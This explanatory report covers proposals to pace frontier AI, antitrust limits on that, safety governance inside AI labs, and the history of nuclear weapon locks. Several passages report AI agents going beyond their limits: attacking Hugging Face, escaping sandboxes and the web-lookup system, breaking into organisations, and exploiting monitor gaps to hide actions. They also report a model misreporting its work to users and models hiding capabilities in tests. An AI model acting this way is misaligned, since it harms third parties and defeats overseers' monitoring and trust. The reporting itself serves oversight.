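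**Limits on automated research.** The economics blog Noahpinion calls limits on automated research the biggest question in the debate over pacing. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said this hadn't happened yet. In September, Amodei used the same term for AI's growing part in building the next generation, which he said was already starting. A law would need to specify which meaning it covers, because a ban on the full version would leave today's partly automated research untouched. In Part 2, Amodei treats the two separately and proposes the waiting period to keep humans involved.

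The length of the wait matters more as AI gets better at research. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop its next model with help from its old model, but only 60 with help from its new one. If it has to wait 14 days before using the new model, it does 14/120 of the work at the old speed and the rest at the new speed, for a total of 67 days. A 90-day wait raises the total to 105 days. If the new model is so good that it cuts the work to 12 days, the 14-day wait doubles the total to about 25 days, and the 90-day wait raises it to 93. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

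The wait applies only to a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could try to avoid it by advancing in many small steps. Evaluators would need records showing which models worked on which research projects. Nobody can measure the pace of self-improvement from outside, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the instrument needed to a speedometer that nobody has built.

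Evaluators have made a first attempt at such a measurement. According to Freedom Bunker, METR, which tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI doing AI research, so without that help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the evaluator Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated. He also says that Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher, believes a cap on the rate of progress is necessary but doesn't know a good way to set one.

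Amodei prefers capability checkpoints to limits on compute, which he thinks developers could get around more easily. If a model reached a set level of skill, for instance at breaking into computers, its developer would have to prove that it had certain safety properties before taking it further. The pace of development would then depend on how quickly safety research produced that proof, much as it depends on the rising safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tests are the weak point because a capable model may recognise one and hide what it can do. Amodei proposes no specific levels and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

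### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Under antitrust law, American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would probably judge a shared method for testing models this way, but a joint promise to delay new models looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

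A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Courts and regulators have some reason to be suspicious, because companies can use agreements on the pace of technology to hold back improvements that the public wants. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

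Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies even from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. A *Lawfare* article treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case. It quotes a June 2026 statement by Anthropic that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Merely offering to coordinate can carry legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, has brought cases against companies for inviting rivals to collude, even when no rival accepted.

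Companies have several possible ways around the problem:

- **A new exemption.** Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He wanted it to cover only cooperation on safety and suggested that governments help to arrange the talks.
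- **Advance guidance.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing.
- **A government-sponsored agreement.** The Defense Production Act lets the government organise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those who take part a defence in antitrust cases. The government would have to want the agreement.
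- **A law that binds each company.** Companies that separately obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with one another. They may also lobby for the rule together, even if it would hurt their competitors.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks. No exemption appears to have been granted by the end of November. Part 2 relies mainly on the last route, a common rule from Congress, which needs no exemption. Congress would have to pass that rule, however, and it hasn't passed any of the three serious AI bills before it.

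### Support that commits nobody

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support within hours of the September essay. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to little until someone says how much and when, and in the stag hunt such statements help only if rivals believe them. Altman's promise on evaluators is more useful because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

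According to Freedom Bunker, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the companies to police themselves, without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. This position is appealing because a company worried about its own model can delay it today. Amodei answers that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. The opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown might leave idle.

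President Trump rejected the idea in September. According to The New Indian Express, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Il Foglio applies Stigler's argument to Anthropic. A company that takes on a burden, such as embedded evaluators, gains an advantage if the state then forces its rivals to do the same. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern as "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales and the illegal sellers who profited from the ban. Il Foglio sees Amodei as both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

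The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a version of the same objection to readers of Part 2. He complained that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

A law that covers only frontier developers would spare most small companies, but it would still burden one about to join the frontier. Audits and paperwork favour the leaders because they cost a small company proportionately more. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would instead help followers catch up, because it holds back the leader. One critic accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage, saying it had missed its own schedule and now wanted the law to make competitors wait. Amodei says the American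 developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of a lead.

The law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed a new model by the full 90 days, it would use up half of a six-month lead, and there would be another wait for the next model. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centres at the same time. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead, particularly as the plan also eventually needs China's cooperation.

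### Is it far too little?

Other critics think the proposals would hardly change anything. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, where he thinks the only safe course is to stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to become critically dangerous once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days, and even six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half.

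Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states would go ahead, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the concern about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want one that included everyone. Mowshowitz also doubts that the proposed risk assessments and tests would restrain a company that wanted to get around them, unless the law specified who judges the results and what happens after a bad result.

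The disagreement with Häggström is mostly about how dangerous AI is. A few extra months between generations of AI systems could be valuable if careful engineering can make AI safe, but they would only postpone disaster if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people.

### Motives before a stock market listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But it notes that Anthropic was winning that race while telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Others read Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) places that view at one end of a range, with calls to stop AI altogether at the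 other.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei presented the six-week training delay as a step towards pacing, but Freedom Bunker reports that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October. The prospectus described the delay as a measure against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei gives both security and alignment as reasons in his essay.

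The earlier disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, and it meant that investors were told about a cost before they bought shares. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice for pacing and how much was security work the company needed anyway. In the same prospectus, Anthropic called a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases essential to staying at the frontier. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint if a rival were then about to take the lead.

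## How much say does safety have inside a development team?

A company that promises to test a model properly, or to delay one, depends on people inside it to keep the promise. Outsiders can't directly observe how much weight those people give safety, but they can look at five things that should reflect it: the people and compute the company gives to safety, the time it allows before a release, who has the right to stop work, who gets to see what, and how the company treats employees who object.

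The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the latest independent ratings. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where a B is worth 3.0 and an A+ 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The domain most relevant to how much say safety has is governance and accountability, where Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

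The institute had to rely on the companies' own accounts for most of this, and a company that discloses little gets a poor grade whether or not its practices are poor. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much this one affected the grades. The evidence predates the July attack on Hugging Face and everything the companies changed after it.

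### People and compute

The institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, reporting ten or more people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind gave no number either. xAI didn't return the survey, and the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

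Anthropic recently transferred technical staff to safety and security, which is a real commitment given how scarce such people are. But outsiders can't calculate what share of its technical staff now works on safety, because they don't know how many technical staff Anthropic has or how many already worked on safety.

None of the five companies publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety, so the 5% in Gan's race model is an assumption. A published share would also need a definition of safety work, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Without one, a company could raise its figure by relabelling existing work.

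### Time before release

In the survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release lasted between two and three weeks. No company publishes how its actual testing time compared with its plan.

Time spent on testing is less useful if the company changes the model afterwards. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they tested. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model's public summary.

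The release date may also be the wrong deadline for safety testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after many teams inside the company had started using it. That order makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but less sense for agents that can break out of a company's own computers, since they can do so before release.

### The right to stop work

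Each company's published rules give some idea of who could stop a release. The table shows those rules as of June 2026, taken mostly from the institute's review.

| Company | Who advises on safety | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, who also has to approve | Chief executive | Must approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
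| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, which can reject the advice | A committee oversees decisions and can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | No stated power over releases |
| xAI | Nobody named | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's rules come closest to giving a safety official a veto, because they require that official's approval as well as the chief executive's. But the chief executive makes the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is good enough. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer runs model development, so the person responsible for finishing a model also approves its release.

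xAI's framework says the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test identifies. That could be true of a particular model. But since the framework doesn't name anyone to weigh them, a bad test result has no definite consequence.

The table may already be out of date for OpenAI. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

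### Access to information

A person with the power to stop a release can't use that power well without knowing what the model does. Outside evaluators learn most from a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gave its evaluators this kind of model, along with the model's written reasoning where they needed it. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's field. Meta gave evaluators several variants of its Muse Spark model before release.

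Evaluators have less freedom to tell the public what they find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the final say over what goes into their safety reports, and OpenAI's evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI says this protects confidential information. One evaluator, METR, did publish its results and said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. Mowshowitz calls the commitment to admit them excellent. But he thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, because even a company acting in good faith has trade secrets to protect.

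Governments may be the last to learn that a model poses a serious risk. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. State laws on reporting incidents fill part of this gap, but a model can fail a test without causing an incident.

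### Protection for people who object

The institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, with help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit. It compared the policies with international standards and scored each item from 0 to 10, giving a 0 where it had no information.

| Average score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
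| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their full policies. The scores for Google, Meta and xAI rely partly on what those companies said about themselves, and xAI's answers date from an earlier survey.

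The policies make it fairly easy to report a concern, but they cover little of what happens afterward, which an employee would want to know when deciding whether to speak up. No company had a stated policy of watching for retaliation after an investigation ended, and none published how many reports it received or what it did about them.

California's frontier AI law also gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them every month on its investigation. Other employees, such as a product engineer who comes across a problem by chance, would have to rely on company policy and older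 laws. Illinois has passed similar provisions.

### How OpenAI's 20% promise failed

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team's task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who ran alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", to use over those four years.

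Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the promise was for a fixed amount, 20% of the compute in 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the promise meant 20% of the 2023 figure, or 0.04 gigawatts, it came to about 7% of the company's compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

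In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal but then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. *Fortune* reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. Its unnamed sources also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the figure.

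The team had a public mandate, a senior leader and a written computing budget. But it couldn't enforce the budget, because other people allocated the chips, and nobody outside could see whether the team had received its share. Its leaders' strongest remaining option was to resign, which made the problem public but left the team without them.

After the team ended, John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research, but he left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. In September 2024 it became an independent board committee without him and gained the authority to delay a release. By 2026 the company described two main safety groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, which cover tests for dangerous capabilities, research on what happens inside models, and oversight of AI agents. OpenAI hasn't announced a compute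 promise to match its earlier one.

### How GPT-6.1 Astra missed its release

OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out long tasks with little human help, and had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company said it had shelved the release.

OpenAI's own safety team had tested the model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. The team found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which didn't name the tests.

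The model was also more persistent than earlier ones, which sometimes gave up when a task got difficult, a tendency OpenAI calls "laziness". Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also make the agent keep going when it ought to stop and ask. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to users. Shelving the model for safety reasons meant giving up an agent that finishes more of its tasks.

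Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Under the company's rules, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the leadership would have accepted or rejected it. The board's committee could also have stepped in. If the leadership agreed with its safety staff, the case shows that the staff's findings carried weight on this occasion, but not what would have happened if the leadership had disagreed.

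OpenAI also hasn't published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed for release, so it's hard to tell how strict the company's standard was. Doing worse than an earlier model on one test doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is still the best public example of safety staff finding a fault in a major product and the company giving up a planned launch because of it.

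### The attack on Hugging Face

Before July 2026, OpenAI had recognised that models could be dangerous during testing. In the spring it told the institute that a model very good at hacking might copy itself out of OpenAI's computers or sabotage research, and that the company was speeding up work on safeguards. A separate AI model already monitored its internal coding agents and reported suspicious actions. But in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

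OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its August technical report and *Fortune*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

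OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its models for release. The company explained in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

On 20 September another agent, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access, got out through the system that looks up web addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Noticing within minutes is a great improvement on July, although the two incidents differed greatly in scale. The delay in stopping the run is less reassuring, because an agent can do a lot in two hours. An operator with clear authority to stop a run on an alarm, or a system that stops it automatically,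 should be much faster.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and internal use that involved outside tools. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said none of these routes would have been trivial to use without alerting its monitors. It fixed the flaws, tightened limits on internet access and improved the systems that monitor agents and shut them down.

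This pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI didn't announce that until 23 October. OpenAI decided for itself that it was ready to resume. It told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they had found that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they hadn't verified this. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents were found only because the company went back through its records after July.

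Anthropic had similar trouble. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later delayed the next model's main training run, and that delay was still in force at the end of November.

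Safety clearly counted for more after the attacks, since both companies gave up training time, one of their most expensive resources. But they did so only after the damage had happened, and the longest of OpenAI's completed pauses lasted weeks. Amodei has gone further, promising that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei has explained how the company would find this out and then act on it.

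### A separate team or safety everywhere?

OpenAI's 2023 safety team was separate from the company's product groups. A separate team can work on problems that won't affect next month's launch, and its managers don't earn promotions by shipping models. Its budget can also be measured. But a company can easily deprive the team of resources or dissolve it, and everyone else may come to think of safety as that team's job.

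The alternative is to put safety staff in every team. They understand the product and hear about problems early, when they are easier to fix. A monitor for agents works better if the engineers who build the agents help to design it. But these staff report to managers with launch dates to meet, and safety work may be the easiest thing to postpone when a deadline approaches. Outsiders also have no way to measure how much safety work is being done. OpenAI spread a safety team through other groups in 2024, and it has published nothing that would show whether the change strengthened safety in those groups or ended the work.

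Banks have long used both arrangements at once. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett applies the banks' approach to AI developers. The teams that build an AI model manage its risks, separate specialists set the standards and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In theory, this addresses the weaknesses of each arrangement, but banks with all three lines still failed in 2008. It also costs more, and each group can assume that another has caught a problem.

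### An independent authority with a veto

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* made the best-known case for giving safety officials real power. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers didn't pursue the requests. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one, and each safe return had made managers more confident. On 1 February the damaged wing let in hot gas as *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

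The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been asked to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. NASA had plenty of safety staff, but their funding came from the programme they were meant to check. The inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster had recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one but gave it no direct authority over safety staff in the shuttle programme.

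The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

An AI developer could copy most of this. Its authority would decide which tests a model must pass, and only it could waive one. A waiver leaves a record of who accepted a risk and why, whereas the managers who allocated chips at OpenAI in 2023 could overrule the safety team without saying so.

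One serious objection to a safety veto is that AI developers have few agreed standards to enforce. NASA's authority could enforce engineering standards built up over decades, such as how much heat a wing panel can take, but the Future of Life Institute found that AI developers rarely define their limits in numbers. Someone with a veto but no agreed standard has to rely on judgment, and can end up approving everything or blocking too much. The other serious objection is that an official who gets blamed for accidents but never for delays will tend to say no, and teams may respond by hiding problems.

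A milder version avoids some of this. The safety official can stop a release for a fixed period, and only a named executive or the board can overrule the decision, in writing. That would require little change at OpenAI, where leadership can already reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The institute's experts wanted to go further and remove leadership's power to do so.

### Can a board do the job?

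Unlike employees, a board can overrule the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and relies mostly on executives for information. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

That dismissal also showed that legal power may give a board little control. OpenAI's non-profit board had no duty to make money for investors and had the legal power to remove Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Most of the directors soon left. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety, led to the dismissal. The episode therefore didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it does suggest that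 a board would need the staff's support to do so.

Anthropic's design is meant to make directors more independent. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its mission as well as its profits, and its non-profit foundation still controls it. Meta and the parent company of Google DeepMind are ordinary companies. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

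These structures allow directors to put safety first but don't require them to. A board would be more useful if it heard directly from safety staff and embedded evaluators, without the chief executive choosing what to pass on.

### When everything else fails

An employee who can't persuade anyone inside the company may go to a regulator or the press. Being able to do this also strengthens the other protections, because a manager is less likely to quietly waive a test if someone on the team can safely report it.

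Companies' behaviour has often been worse than their policies. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could strip former employees of their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after *Vox* revealed them, in the same week that the leaders of its 20% team resigned. Meta scored reasonably well for its written policy, but it obtained a ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. There are no public reports of Anthropic or xAI retaliating against a whistleblower. For Anthropic, which gave up non-disparagement clauses in 2024, that may reflect good practice, or it may mean that nobody has tested the policy.

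When someone who raised concerns is fired, the reason is often in dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Outsiders can't tell whether that was the real reason. Neither can colleagues who might raise concerns of their own, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep them quiet.

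Whistleblowing also has drawbacks. A report can expose trade secrets or details that help an attacker, and an employee who sees only part of a project may misread it. Confidential reports to a regulator with technical staff reduce both problems. But employees can only report problems they know about, and in July 2026 nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what its agents were doing until after the attack.

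## Why do safety techniques that work go unused?

Safety staff with the power to stop a launch still need techniques that are ready to use. Researchers usually first show in a paper that a technique works on a small model or a standard test. Someone then has to repeat the result on a much larger model, rebuild the research code so that it runs reliably for millions of users, and persuade a manager to switch it on. Many techniques go unused because no one completes all of these steps.

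Often it is nobody's job to turn a safety technique from a paper into part of a product, because researchers earn credit for publishing and product engineers for shipping features. The manager who has to approve the work also sees the loss of speed or customers before any benefit.

Some techniques don't scale. Suppose the hypothetical monitor for AI agents stops one harmless action in 1,000, which would look excellent in a trial. A developer whose agents take 100 million actions a day would get about 100,000 false alarms a day. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the developer would need more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts.

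Even a cheap safety technique that scales well can go unused if it benefits people other than those who would adopt it, as when a monitor protects strangers' computers.

The American military faced several of these obstacles in adopting two devices for nuclear weapons, one to prevent unauthorised use and one to prevent accidents. Engineers had working versions of both years before all the weapons had them.

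### Locks for weapons in Europe

By the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in several allied countries, and some of the weapons were for use on allied aircraft and missiles. American law let only the president authorise their use, but many had no lock to stop the people holding them from using them without permission. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

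According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the armed forces strongly opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that a lock might make a weapon fail in a war.

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, addressed the second fear in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He admitted that the available lock had shortcomings but thought it was so simple that it wouldn't make the weapons less reliable. In a crisis, commanders could give the codes to American officers in the field, making the weapons as ready to fire as before. He expected the locks to stop a single deranged soldier and to deter troops from firing without orders. They couldn't guarantee that an enemy who seized a weapon would never get it to work.

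Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The widest covered all the weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for aircraft on carriers. It was expected to cost about $23 million and be finished by August 1964. Kennedy chose it on 6 June 1962. The money was to come from an extra appropriation for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, so the armed services didn't have to cut anything else to pay for it.

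The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave top priority to the programme for putting locks on nuclear weapons. Even so, Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and that half the locks in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for some bombs. Bellovin also writes that a military advantage won the generals over. With locks, they could place short-range weapons near the front without giving the Soviet army usable bombs if it captured them.

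### Was the launch code really all zeros?

Kennedy's order didn't cover Minuteman, the long-range missile the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on Minuteman locks until a feasibility report was ready. The launch centres did have a panel with eight numbered wheels, which had to show the right code before the crew could unlock the missiles.

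In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the Minuteman launch code had been 00000000 and every crew knew it. He said the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Many people, including Bellovin, have repeated the story as fact. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman.

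Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual required crews to keep the wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone doesn't show what they did in a launch, but the launch checklist only required the crew to turn a switch, with no step for entering a different code. The 1978 manual required them to insert an unlock code first.

The official 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, supports Blair on the main point. It describes removing the code from the launch centres so that crews would receive it only with an order to fire. Until then, crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever digits the wheels showed. According to Blair, the Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before a launch, but didn't mention that this requirement began only in 1977.

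Blair says the change happened because the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That broke the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the withheld code made up for it. As in Europe, the lock became attractive once it solved a problem the military already had.

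### Strong links and weak links

A coded lock may not prevent an accident, because fire or a crash can send stray electricity to the detonators. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of its two hydrogen bombs from exploding. In 1968 another bomber crashed near an American base at Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

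That year the Defense Department limited the chance of a warhead going off to one in a million per accident. By 1972, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, had a design that could meet this limit. They put the parts needed for detonation inside a sealed region and covered its few electrical openings with two switches called strong links. One switch closes only when an operator enters a specific signal. The other closes only after motion that matches the weapon's proper flight, such as the spin of a falling bomb.

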